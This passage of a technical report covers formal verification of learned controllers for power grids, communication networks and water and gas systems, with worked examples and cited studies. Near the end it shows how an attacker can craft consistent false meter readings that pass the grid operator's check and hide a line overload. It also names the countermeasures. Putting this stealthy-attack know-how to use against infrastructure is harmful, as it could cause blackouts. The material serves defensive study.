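Suppose two voltage controllers, A and B, share a local network. Let x_A and x_B be the voltage deviations at their connections, in percent. At each step A's controller halves its own deviation, a fifth of B's deviation carries over, and changes in demand add a disturbance w of at most 0.6 in either direction:

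x_A,next = 0.5·x_A + 0.2·x_B + w

B follows the same rule with the letters swapped. To prove that both deviations stay within 2%:

1. Assume that B's deviation is within 2%.
2. Prove A's guarantee under that assumption. If A's deviation is within 2% now, the next one is at most 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.0.
3. Prove B's guarantee in the same way, assuming that A's deviation is within 2%.
4. Discharge the assumptions, which means showing that they follow from the guarantees. Here A guarantees exactly what B assumes, and B guarantees what A assumes.
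5. Check that both deviations start within 2%.

Each proof involves one controller and one number from outside. A thousand controllers need a thousand proofs, or one if they are identical and have identical surroundings. If the controller is a neural network, linear bound propagation could supply the inequality in step 2.

Each step of the proof above goes from the present deviations to the next ones. Both deviations start within the limit, so both are within it after one step, therefore after two, and so on. This order in time keeps the argument from being circular, even though A relies on B and B relies on A. If both statements concerned the same moment, they would not prove that either deviation is within the limit, because "A is within 2% if B is" and "B is within 2% if A is" are both true when both deviations are 10%.

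Capucci and Myers build this ordering into their definition of a part. Its output v(s) depends only on its present state s, and an input i affects only the next state u(s, i). A certified part satisfies

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

where φ describes the safe states, α is the assumption about inputs and γ is the guarantee about outputs. To connect several parts, an engineer must also prove that their guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply the assumption of every part. If two inverters react to each other faster than the model's time step, this ordering no longer matches the real system.

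The reasoning also covers only rules that something never happens. Suppose two chargers are each required to reduce power once the other has done so. If both wait forever, they meet this requirement without ever reducing power. Capucci and Myers leave more general properties over time to future work, although a designer can often express a deadline as a "never" rule by adding a timer to the state.

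### Slack and passivity

The proof for A and B has no margin left. With three such neighbours instead of one, the bound in step 2 becomes 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8, and the proof fails even though no controller has changed.

Lyapunov functions have the same limitation. Suppose parts A and B each have one, and their interaction satisfies

dV_A/dt ≤ −V_A + 0.3·V_B and dV_B/dt ≤ −V_B + 0.3·V_A

Adding the two inequalities shows that the total V = V_A + V_B satisfies dV/dt ≤ −0.7·V, so the combined system is stable. Capucci and Myers call the amount that the connection subtracts from the decay rate the *slack*, which here is 0.3 out of 1. If five parts all affect one another this strongly, the connections subtract 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the sum no longer proves stability. With 1,000 parts, each effect would have to be below 1/999. The real system may still be stable, since the bound treats every interaction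 as harmful.

Capucci and Myers prove general rules for such combinations, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Their framework covers step-by-step controllers, systems with random behaviour and differential equations. They leave turning it into a practical tool to future work. Their worked example for Lyapunov functions is a chain in which one system drives the next, a case control theorists had already solved. They do not apply the rules to a power grid.

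Passivity, a standard decentralised condition in power systems, avoids this limit on the number of parts. A part with input u and output y is passive if it has a stored energy S, never negative, that satisfies

dS/dt ≤ u·y

so that it cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. Connect two passive parts so that u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁. Their total energy then changes at a rate of at most −y₂·y₁ + y₁·y₂ = 0. Connecting more parts in the same way cannot make the total grow either. The owner of a device can therefore test it without knowing what else is on the network.

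In the energy proof for learned frequency control, for example, each inverter that meets its condition adds a term that is never positive. The sum of these terms is therefore never positive, even with a million inverters.

This argument fails if the chargers respond with a delay. Suppose each of 1 million chargers reduces its 7 kW in proportion to the fall in frequency, reaching zero at 49.5 Hz. Together they reduce demand by 14 GW per hertz. On the grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds, the coefficient a in the earlier delay equation is 50 × 14 / 300, or 2.3 per second. With no other damping, the grid is stable only for delays below π/(2a), about 0.67 seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds is well below this limit, but with the same delay, more than about 3.4 million of these chargers, all charging, would make the grid unstable.

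A device can also be passive in one pair of quantities and not in another. Most chargers hold their power constant, so they draw more current when the voltage falls, whereas a resistor, which is passive, would draw less. A charger that helps stabilise frequency may therefore make a local voltage problem worse.

### Oxford's SAGEflex project

SAGEflex, an Oxford project funded by ARIA, concerns these devices. The university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* explains that system operators and aggregators have not adopted multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to coordinate, because it lacks safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn, who works on power systems, and the machine-learning researcher Jakob Foerster lead the project.

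*ARIA SAGEflex*, from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists three objectives: a curriculum of test problems of varying scale and complexity, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper" approach to safe AI. The laboratory lists two key outputs from 2026, a training method and a study of data centres, but does not yet list the curriculum. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first multi-agent benchmark for switching and redispatch in transmission grids.

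Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe the training method in *GradMAP* and tested it on networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 homes. The largest test used a standard 123-bus local network with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. Each device has its own neural network, with eight inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units. Every 15 minutes, this neural network sets the device's power level using local measurements, the time, the weather and electricity prices, without communicating with the other devices.

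Training takes place centrally, in a simulator that solves the AC power flow. The program calculates how each home's power affects the worst voltage violation and adjusts all the networks to reduce a weighted sum of costs and violations. While violations persist, it raises their weight λ:

λ_next = max(0, λ + 150·violation)

These calculations are slow, so the method reuses each set of results for 80 updates and penalises changes that move the networks' outputs too far from where the results were valid. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, three to five times faster than a version that recalculated for every update.

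On a day kept out of training, the largest voltage violation was 0.0095 per unit, compared with 0.0362 when training ignored the network. All three phases still exceeded the upper limit of 1.05, and the peak on one phase rose from 1.0489 to 1.0550. Accounting for the network in training also raised that day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724, about 6%. Over 31 test days, the method cost about 12% less than a naive baseline, but in that baseline the batteries did nothing and the generators always ran at full power.

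GradMAP reports test results but gives no formal guarantee for the network. The simulation keeps devices within their own energy, temperature and ramp limits by clipping any command that would break them, but keeping voltages within limits depends on penalties during training. The tests use 15-minute steps, which are too long to show whether the devices would cause fast oscillations.

The other output uses AI data centres for primary frequency response. A controller trained by reinforcement learning caps the power of graphics processors (GPUs), which slow down to stay under the caps. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC*, a licensing offer for this technology, says that such services need an accurate response in less than a second, at up to megawatt scale. It also says that operators in Great Britain activated less than 1% of the power capacity in 2024, so the interruption to computing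 might be small.

Zhou's slides in *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres* show one GPU following a rapidly changing target, with a new cap every half second. The combined response of 50 GPUs is smoother, but the slides give no error figures. If the GPUs' errors are independent, the relative error of all 50 together should be about a seventh of the error of one, but a delay that they all share does not average out. PSAL Oxford says the work "demonstrated the potential" of the approach, but neither PSAL Oxford nor the slides mention a formal guarantee.

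*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports a slower response in a separate London trial, where a computing cluster cut its power by up to 40% on the system operator's command, responding in under a minute. That is useful for redispatch, but a response that takes most of a minute comes too late to stop the first fall in frequency.

### Simulations with more and more AI operators

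The RAND simulations mentioned earlier, in which grid performance declined as more operators used AI, come from a working paper without formal peer review. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model of companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, which includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and demand. In each round, one randomly chosen operator may change its output or consumption. It picks action a with a probability proportional to

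exp(T·payoff(a))

so it usually picks a good action but occasionally a bad one. A higher T makes bad choices rarer.

Tapia and colleagues simulated a market in which operators with AI could choose any of their possible actions, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. They gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators on each side of the market and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each number. With three on each side, the combined payoff improved quickly and then stayed fairly stable. With six or more, a growing number of runs fell from near the best level, about zero, towards a much worse one, about −4.5 million in the model's units. In the original model, no run that reached the lower level recovered.

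Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to the wider choice of moves, which lets an operator occasionally make a large, harmful move that the next operator may be unable to offset. Operators without AI seemed to stabilise the system because their mistakes were small. RAND's popular account instead blames the decline on confusion among operators without AI, but the model does not represent such confusion.

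Part of the decline may occur simply because operators with AI take more of the turns. Suppose a wide choice of moves leads to a disastrous one once in 1,000 turns. If operators with AI take 100 of the 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If they take all of them, it is 63%. So the decline doesn't necessarily require any subtle interaction between the operators.

In this experiment, "AI" means a longer list of options, not a trained model. Tapia and colleagues tried three other advantages, one at a time: more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections and a higher T. None produced a similar decline. They could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version also fell to the lower level in some runs without any AI. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. The results are a reason to test large numbers of controllers together,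 but they cannot be used to estimate what share of AI operators would be dangerous on a real grid.

### Certifying one controller at a time

In these simulations, each operator with AI followed the same rule throughout, and only the number of such operators changed. Testing one of them, or even three on each side, would have given a reassuring result. Similarly, the chargers with a 0.2-second delay are safe in a fleet of 1 million but unsafe in a fleet of 4 million.

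A certificate for one device has to state its assumptions about the other devices, such as the greatest total response in gigawatts per hertz, the longest delay and how strongly neighbouring devices affect the device. The device's owner can prove the guarantee but usually cannot check these assumptions. A grid operator could check them using only the stated assumptions and guarantees, without seeing anyone's software, but would have to repeat the check as the number of devices grows.

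Software updates also need a check, because a manufacturer can change a million controllers overnight. If each controller runs a 7 kW charger and the manufacturer updates 1% of them first, a fault that switches all the updated chargers at once changes demand by 70 MW, which ordinary reserves can cover, instead of 7 GW.

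## Communication networks and other infrastructure

Like power grids, communication networks contain thousands of devices that react to each other, and some network engineers already use formal verification in their daily work. They mostly verify configurations, the files of rules that determine where each router forwards traffic and what it blocks. Learned controllers that manage the traffic itself are newer, and researchers have proved much less about them.

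### Packets as points, routers as functions

Every packet carries a header with its source, its destination and a few other fields. The five fields that filtering rules use most often take up 104 bits in IPv4. They have 2¹⁰⁴ possible combinations of values, or about 2 × 10³¹, which is far too many to test one by one.

Header space analysis works with sets of headers instead. It describes each router by a function T, where T(S) is the set of packets that leaves on a given link when the set S arrives. Following a path means applying one function after another, T₃(T₂(T₁(S))). Most requirements then become statements about sets:

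- Reachability: every packet in S that enters at A arrives at B.
- Isolation: the set of packets that can travel from A to B is empty.
- No loops: no packet returns to a router it has already passed with its header unchanged.

Suppose three routers handle three-bit addresses. Customers with addresses starting with 11 move from router C to router A. An engineer changes the rule at C but forgets the one at A.

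| Router | Rules before | Rules after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0xx: deliver here; 1xx: send to B | unchanged |
| B | 0xx: send to A; 1xx: send to C | unchanged |
| C | 0xx: send to A; 1xx: deliver here | 0xx: send to A; 10x: deliver here; 11x: send to A |

A verifier starts with all eight addresses at A. Router A delivers 0xx and sends 1xx to B, which passes the whole set to C. Under the new rules, C delivers 10x and sends 11x back to A, which sends it to B again. Because the packets for 110 and 111 return to A with the same headers, they will circulate until their hop counters run out. The verifier finds the loop for every affected address in three steps, and three would also be enough with 32-bit addresses.

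A rule at A that delivers 11x packets removes the loop. If the engineer adds it before changing C, the loop never occurs. If C changes first, packets circulate until the engineer adds the rule at A, and checking only the final configuration would not reveal the temporary loop.

### Checking a change before making it

Routers work out most of their forwarding rules themselves by exchanging messages, so a verifier that starts from configuration files has to predict the result. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe an open-source verifier that does this in four stages:

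1. It translates the files of different manufacturers into one common format.
2. It simulates the routing protocols, for given link conditions and given messages from outside networks, to obtain each router's forwarding rules.
3. It computes which packets can travel where. It stores sets of headers as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs of yes-or-no questions about individual bits.
4. If a property fails, it shows a packet that breaks the property and a similar one that does not.

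The research prototype of Batfish found many errors in two large university networks, and *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that the operators confirmed most of them. By the time of a keynote at APNet (2024), more than 50 companies used Batfish, and Oracle had built a tool on top of it for its cloud networks. Amazon and Microsoft have built their own verifiers. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who expected a change to affect two routers, but repeated checks showed that ten needed new configurations.

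Batfish is fast enough for everyday use. For a data-centre network with 2,735 devices and almost 16 million routes, a laptop can read the files, derive the forwarding rules and answer 100 reachability questions in about five minutes. But that covers only one set of link conditions. Deriving the rules takes about 200 seconds and the network has 40,126 links, so repeating the full calculation for the loss of each link in turn would take the laptop about three months. Checking N-1 security takes a lot of computation here too, unless the verifier can reuse work from one case to the next.

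The model of each router can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues traced most such errors to behaviour that manufacturers had not documented, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined routing policy. They now compare Batfish with real router software in small test networks, which has reduced the errors but cannot rule them out.

Specifications can also be ambiguous. "Hosts in A should reach hosts in B" may mean that every host in A must reach every host in B, or only that some host in A must reach some host in B. Batfish can also report violations that engineers do not care about, such as a blocked packet with a forged source address. Most of these findings come from the company that developed Batfish commercially, but Batfish's developers are open about its limits. They say that only a minority of organisations generate and test configuration changes automatically,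 and they see this lack of automation as the main obstacle to wider use.

### Would a check have stopped these outages?

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services went offline for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance someone had issued a command to assess capacity on the backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

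The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into internet addresses. According to Communications of the ACM, the servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them. Withdrawing routes is sensible when one site loses its connection, because traffic can go to another, but in this case every site lost its connection at once.

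A correct check of the command's effects would very probably have prevented the outage. Losing every backbone link violates both the property "every data centre can reach every other" and a simple cap on how many routers one command may take out of service. But Facebook already had a check, and it had a bug, so part of the lesson is that the checker needs verifying too. Nobody outside the company can say whether a proof would have caught the bug, because Facebook has not disclosed the command, the tool or the bug. A verifier that modelled only the routers would also have missed the DNS servers' part in the outage.

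The Canadian operator Rogers had a different kind of failure on 8 July 2022. The executive summary of CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, an independent review for the telecommunications regulator, traces it to the sixth phase of an upgrade. Staff removed a filter from the distribution routers, which direct traffic between the core and the parts of the network that connect customers. Routing information then flooded the core routers and crashed them (CRTC, 2024). Mobile and fixed services shared the same core, so both failed, along with access to emergency calls. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted more than 24 hours, according to BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes*.

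The Rogers change might well have passed a standard reachability check. Removing a filter on routing information adds routes, and a simulated router can hold all of them unless the model includes the router's real capacity. The change would have violated the property "no core router receives more than N routes", with N set below the number at which the hardware crashes. A verifier that simulates routing can easily count the routes, but someone has to specify that property for it to be checked.

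The review found that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the crash. Like a hard cap on a battery's output, such a limit works during operation and needs no model of the rest of the network. Cartt.ca reports that Rogers has since added safeguards against this kind of flooding.

Both companies also lost some of the tools they needed for repairs. Facebook explained that engineers could not reach the data centres by their normal means and that the loss of DNS had broken many internal tools (quoted in a post on the network operators' mailing list NANOG, 2021). Rogers' operations centre had no backup connection through another provider, so staff had to travel to remote sites. Operators can easily check for this weakness in advance by removing every core router from the model and testing whether the operations centre can still reach the equipment.

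### What researchers have proved about learned traffic control

A network can become congested even when its forwarding rules are correct. A sender that transmits too fast fills router queues, and one that transmits too slowly wastes capacity. A congestion controller sets the sending rate, often by adjusting the congestion window, which is the amount of data that may be in transit at once. TCP Cubic, a hand-written controller, treats packet loss as its main sign of congestion. *CCLab (2026)* describes several learned alternatives, including Aurora, which uses a neural network to adjust the sending rate, and Orca, which uses a neural network to periodically correct a conventional controller's window.

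In 2021 Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied Marabou, a neural-network verifier, to Aurora, to a job scheduler and to Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video. They could check, for example, whether Pensieve ever requests the highest quality when its buffer is nearly empty and recent throughput is at a specified low value. They also checked sequences of decisions with bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a limited number of steps. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* added k-induction, which can cover sequences of any length by proving that k good steps in a row are always followed by another.

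The early checks of single decisions applied only around particular inputs that a person had picked. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead cover whole ranges by comparing two copies of the same network π:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every state x in the range and every small change s

Here f measures how much the action changes and d is the largest acceptable change. For Aurora, one property is that a slightly higher share of acknowledged packets must not turn a clear increase in sending rate into a clear decrease.

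The Aurora network has nine inputs and three layers of 128 units. Zangooei and colleagues had to use a retrained version with ReLU units, because many verifiers cannot handle the original's curved activation functions. When each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range, three verifiers each proved the same three properties. Over the full range, one verifier found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

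The first result covers only about 4% of the whole input box, because it includes 70% of the range of each of nine inputs, and 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. Normal traffic may stay mostly within that region, but a controller's behaviour matters most in unusual conditions.

They found a more striking failure in CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. CMARS has 19 inputs and two or three layers of 32 neurons. In a lightly loaded state, it gave one group 3 of 30 units of capacity. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised that to 29 units. Ordinary measurement noise could be larger than that change in the inputs.

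Smaller networks were easier to verify. A version of Pensieve with 27,142 parameters earned nearly the same training reward as one with 103,174, and about 45% fewer of its checks ended as "unknown". Further training changed some results from safe to unsafe.

### Training for a certificate

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, put the verifier into the training loop, as others have done for OPF surrogates. They later renamed the system Canopy. It builds on Orca, whose window is

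window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

where the neural network outputs a, between −1 and 1. The learned part can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter or quadruple it. In one test, Cubic asked for a window above 100 while Orca kept forcing it below 50, and the sending rate collapsed.

The main specification requires that the congestion window not grow when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and not shrink when they have all been in the bottom quarter. Interval bounds show how much of the neural network's possible output satisfies each requirement, and training rewards a larger share.

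The researchers then computed a certificate at every step of their tests. The trained controller had a full certificate for the high-delay rule at 50–66% of steps and for the low-delay rule at 62–71%, which was 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share. The researchers also trained a second controller so that 5% noise in the measured delay would change the window by at most 1%. It had a certificate at 44–70% of steps, compared with under 5% for Orca.

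Even the better controller lacked a certificate for the first specification at 29–50% of steps. Some of those steps may have been safe, because interval bounds are loose. Each certificate also varies only the delay and fixes the other inputs at their measured values, so it doesn't cover a different loss rate or throughput. On links with large buffers, the 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% lower than Orca's, but use of the link's capacity was also up to 7.5% lower.

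Each of these certificates covers a single decision. Yang and colleagues say that verifying properties of a sequence of decisions would require a model of how the network responds, which usually involves strong assumptions. The response is hard to model because other senders share the same queues and can all change their sending rates at once.

### A filter for packet queues

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, avoid verifying the learned controller by putting a filter between it and the router. If a queue holds q, at most A more can arrive before the next decision and the limit is Q, the router must remove at least

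q + A − Q

Suppose a queue holds 40 kilobytes, up to 30 more may arrive in the next millisecond, and the limit is 50. The router must then remove at least 20. If a second queue needs 10 removed and the link can carry 30 per millisecond, the link has just enough capacity for both. But real schedulers do not always deliver the requested service. If this one guarantees only 80% of it, only 24 kilobytes are certain to be sent, and the router has to drop the other 6.

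The filter can drop packets, but grid operators disconnect customers only as a last resort. Senders can usually retransmit lost data, whereas a disconnected customer has no power until someone restores it. If the filter may drop packets without limit, it can always keep the queues short, even by delivering nothing. The specification therefore also needs minimum service levels, which may make it impossible to meet all the requirements at once. In that case the filter reports the conflict, withdraws its guarantee and uses a fallback that violates the constraints as little as possible.

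Bilal and colleagues also let each router pass on an upper bound on the traffic it will send, which becomes the next router's assumption. This assume-guarantee reasoning works directly when traffic never returns to the same router. When traffic can loop back, they require any increase in the bounds to shrink with each trip around the loop, so the bounds settle at finite values.

Checking took an average of 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512, so the filter fits within a one-millisecond cycle. But the researchers did not record which processor they used, and they tested only a Python simulation. The guarantee also fails if arriving traffic exceeds the limit A, which cannot be derived from the router's configuration.

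### Switching off radio cells

In mobile networks, a learned controller can do a task closer to grid scheduling. A base station uses power even when it carries little traffic, so an operator can save energy by switching off some cells at night and having neighbouring cells carry their traffic. The controller must still provide coverage everywhere and enough capacity for all users.

A safe decision has to allow for the time a cell takes to wake up. If present demand is D, demand can grow at a rate of at most r, waking takes τ seconds and the remaining cells can carry C, the rule is

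D + r·τ ≤ C

Suppose the remaining cells can carry 100 megabits per second, demand can grow by 2 megabits per second every second, and cells that are switched off take 30 seconds to wake. Demand could then grow by 60 megabits per second before the other cells are back on, so the controller may switch them off only while demand is at most 40 megabits per second. A shield can enforce this rule on any trained policy, so that a bad forecast wastes energy but does not interrupt service.

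The guarantee again depends on r. A crowd leaving a stadium can raise demand much faster than an ordinary evening does, and an r large enough for every crowd would keep most cells on all night. An operator could use a higher r near stadiums on match days, but that would not cover an unannounced gathering. Sufficient total capacity also does not guarantee coverage, because a phone in a valley may be able to reach only one cell. The specification therefore needs a separate rule for each place, and those rules rely on a radio map, which is an estimate.

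### Why configuration is the easier case

| | Electricity grid | Network configuration | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Mostly continuous, with some switches | Discrete rules and header bits | Queues and sending rates, nearly continuous |
| Quality of the model | Good equations, uncertain settings and loads | Nearly exact where router behaviour is documented | Poor, because it depends on users and other senders |
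| Speed | Milliseconds to hours | Engineers can wait minutes for a check | Often milliseconds |
| Reversing an error | Hours after a blackout; equipment may be damaged | Restore the old files, if the routers are still reachable | Often seconds, by sending lost data again |
| Who owns the parts | Many generators, network companies and customers | Usually one company, up to its border | Each sender runs its own controller |

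A router configuration is already written in an exact language, and the routers follow the same text that the verifier reads. The grid has no equivalent, since a relay in the field may have a different setting from the required one on file, as the Iberian blackout showed. A configuration also stays fixed during verification, and packets do not change its rules.

When a learned controller manages network traffic, its actions change the queues, which changes what it and every other sender measure next, usually after a delay. Frequency control in power grids poses the same closed-loop problem, but traffic has no physical law as well established as the swing equation to describe how the rest of the system responds. Errors in traffic control do less damage, so trials on live traffic are more acceptable than trials on a live grid.

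### Water and gas

Water networks usually change slowly because tanks store hours of supply. If a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour, a tank holding 5,000 can supply it for ten hours without pumping. A person can therefore approve each of the controller's decisions, or a program can simulate a whole day before accepting one.

Water quality limits how much an operator can rely on storage. Chlorine protects water on its way to customers, but it decays. At 2% an hour, a concentration of 0.5 milligrams per litre falls to 0.2 in about 46 hours. A tank large enough to cover 50 hours without pumping would hold water for 50 hours on average. A specification that only required full tanks would lead a controller to deliver stale water. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning agents to schedule pumps in simulated networks, mainly to save electricity. Such an agent needs limits on both the level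 and the age of the water.

Valves and pumps can still cause fast failures. Suddenly stopping water that moves at one metre per second raises the pressure by roughly 10 bar, enough to burst a weak pipe. A fixed limit on how fast valves may close prevents this, whatever commands a learned scheduler sends.

Gas pipelines store energy in the gas they contain. A pipeline 100 kilometres long and 0.9 metres wide holds roughly 700 megawatt-hours more for each extra bar of pressure, about 17 times the 150 gigawatt-seconds stored in the rotors of the example grid. Operators therefore have time to correct many imbalances, but they must keep the pressure within limits at every delivery point and the energy content of the gas within the range that burners can use. A gas-fired power station that starts up to support the electricity grid draws on this stored gas, so a plan that is safe for the grid may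 still leave the pipeline pressure too low hours later.

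## What a proof about a grid assumes

Every guarantee for a learned controller is conditional. For a grid, the conditions are:

1. *Model:* the real grid behaves like one of the models that the proof covers.
2. *Measurements:* the controller's inputs are no more wrong, and no older, than the proof allows.
3. *Software:* the installed program computes the function that the verifier analysed, and the verifier made no mistake.
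4. *Specification:* the formula rules out everything the operator wants to avoid.

The controller is safe if all four conditions hold for as long as it runs. If any of them fails, the controller may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it. As with simulated tests, the chance of harm is at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails, so a more rigorous verifier adds little when the main doubt is about the model. The specification can also fail, as described earlier, for example by permitting a controller to cut off towns.

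### Proving a whole set of models safe

Operators never know their grid exactly. Demand changes, crews take lines out of service, and the energy stored in rotors depends on which plants are running. Robust verification deals with this by proving that the controller meets its specification for every model in a set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. On a grid, a proof can assume that each town's demand lies between 60% and 100% of nominal, so nobody has to predict what people will switch on.

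A larger set is more likely to contain the real grid, but it is also harder to prove safe. Take a battery that measures the frequency deviation x once a second and supplies G gigawatts per hertz of deviation until the next measurement. On a 50 Hz grid with E gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and no other imbalance, the swing equation gives

x_next = (1 − 25·G/E)·x

If the specification requires the deviation to shrink by at least half every second, the factor in front of x must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for every E in the set.

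| Stored energy covered (GW·s) | Best fixed G (GW per Hz) | Largest size of the factor | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 150 | 4.8 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 50 to 150 | 3.0 | 0.50 | Yes, with no margin |
| 40 to 150 | 2.5 | 0.58 | No |

With plenty of stored energy, the battery corrects too little, and with very little, it overshoots. Over the widest range, no fixed G avoids both problems. The designer can relax the specification or give the controller an estimate of E so it can use a different G in each range. But the proof then relies on that estimate, so some of the uncertainty moves from the model to the measurements.

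A verifier can treat a continuous quantity such as E as another input with a bounded range. Lines are either in or out of service, so each combination of working lines is a separate model, and covering double outages means checking every pair of lines. The energy proof for frequency controllers that are increasing functions largely avoids these separate checks, because its condition does not depend on the network's layout.

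Inverters are harder to model. Manufacturers often keep their control software secret and give operators a compiled model, which engineers can run but not read. Most verifiers need the equations. An engineer can train a neural network to imitate the compiled model and allow for an error ε:

next state = network's prediction + ε

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses such a model to search control programs for sequences of decisions that could cause physical damage, with a water tank as one of its cases. In the paper, an upper bound on the model's error "is assumed to be given". For a confidential inverter, somebody would have to find that bound. Running the compiled model many times gives only the largest error found so far. To bound the error between tested inputs, the engineer also needs a limit on how quickly the error can change as the inputs change, which depends on the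 confidential software. Even with such a limit, trying every combination of 20 values for each of ten inputs takes about 10 trillion runs.

The manufacturer is better placed to do this part of the proof. It could prove that its inverter is passive, or responds within a stated delay, and publish only that property for the operator to use as an assumption. An independent inspector could read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

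### Noisy, late and false measurements

If the battery's meter is wrong by e, the battery responds to x + e. Writing k for 25·G/E, the deviation follows

x_next = (1 − k)·x − k·e

If the error never exceeds ē, the deviation eventually stays within k·ē/(1 − |1 − k|). This bound equals ē when k = 0.5 and 3ē when k = 1.5. In the second case, a meter accurate to 0.01 Hz could leave the frequency 0.03 Hz from nominal. That deviation is harmless, but a specification has to allow for it.

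Learned controllers need a more general method. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) observe that once a controller is fixed, measurement error acts like any other disturbance. For each starting state, their method computes how close the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the system to failure. If the remaining margin is positive, the starting state is safe.

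Lin and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer. They measured the network's errors on test images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. The proof succeeded for bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors and failed at 99.7%. With different steering settings it succeeded at 99.7%, so the analysis also helped to find a better controller.

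The proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. If the camera takes one image a second and the errors are independent, about 6% of 20-second runs contain at least one of these errors. One large error won't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't rule that out.

For a rover steering around obstacles, the method's worst-case analysis also identified many unsafe starting states that Lin and colleagues missed when they simulated 10,000 random runs from each state. But the method stores a value at every point of a grid of states. The aircraft analysis used 101 points for each of three variables, about a million in all. At 100 points per variable, the 19 variables of the New England test system would require 10³⁸ points, so for now the method suits a single inverter better than a transmission network.

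A proof needs a separate bound on delay, because a response that is stable with a delay of 0.2 seconds may be unstable with a delay of 0.7. Most communication links occasionally have delays much longer than their typical one. A controller can check the time stamp on each message and switch to a local rule when the message is older than a set limit. The proof then has to cover only delays up to that limit and the switch itself.

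False data can be worse than noise because an attacker can choose errors that agree with each other. Control centres estimate the state of the grid from more readings than they strictly need, and use the surplus to detect bad ones. In the linear approximation, the readings z depend on the voltage angles θ:

z = H·θ + e

where H describes the lines and e is the measurement error. The estimator finds the angles θ̂ that fit best and raises an alarm if the residual z − H·θ̂ is too large. Suppose an attacker adds H·c to the readings, for any chosen shift c in the angles. Then

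z + H·c = H·(θ + c) + e

The estimated angles shift by c and the residual does not change at all, so this check cannot detect the attack.

In the triangle of three identical lines, suppose bus 1 sends 135 MW to bus 3. The direct line carries 90 MW, above its limit of 80, and the path through bus 2 carries 45. If the attacker changes only the direct line's reading to 70, the readings are inconsistent and the check can catch the change. If the attacker also reports 35 MW on each of the other two lines, and 105 MW for both the generation at bus 1 and the demand at bus 3, the readings satisfy every equation. A verified controller that uses these readings does not respond to the overload, and neither does a shield that uses the same estimate.

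Protecting some of the meters limits the attack. If the operator protects only the generation reading of 135 MW, the attacker can still report 70, 65 and 5 MW on the lines, with an invented customer drawing 60 MW at bus 2. Protecting a second, independent reading prevents this, because there are only two unknown angles. In general, an operator needs to protect as many independent readings as there are unknown angles, which is 999 on a grid with 1,000 buses. A battery that measures frequency at its own terminals doesn't depend on this estimate. Frequency is nearly the same across the grid, so comparing readings from neighbouring devices can expose a faulty or altered sensor.

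### The program that runs and the program someone verified

Many verifiers treat a neural network's arithmetic as exact operations on real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs running the same network can therefore return slightly different answers if they add its terms in different orders.

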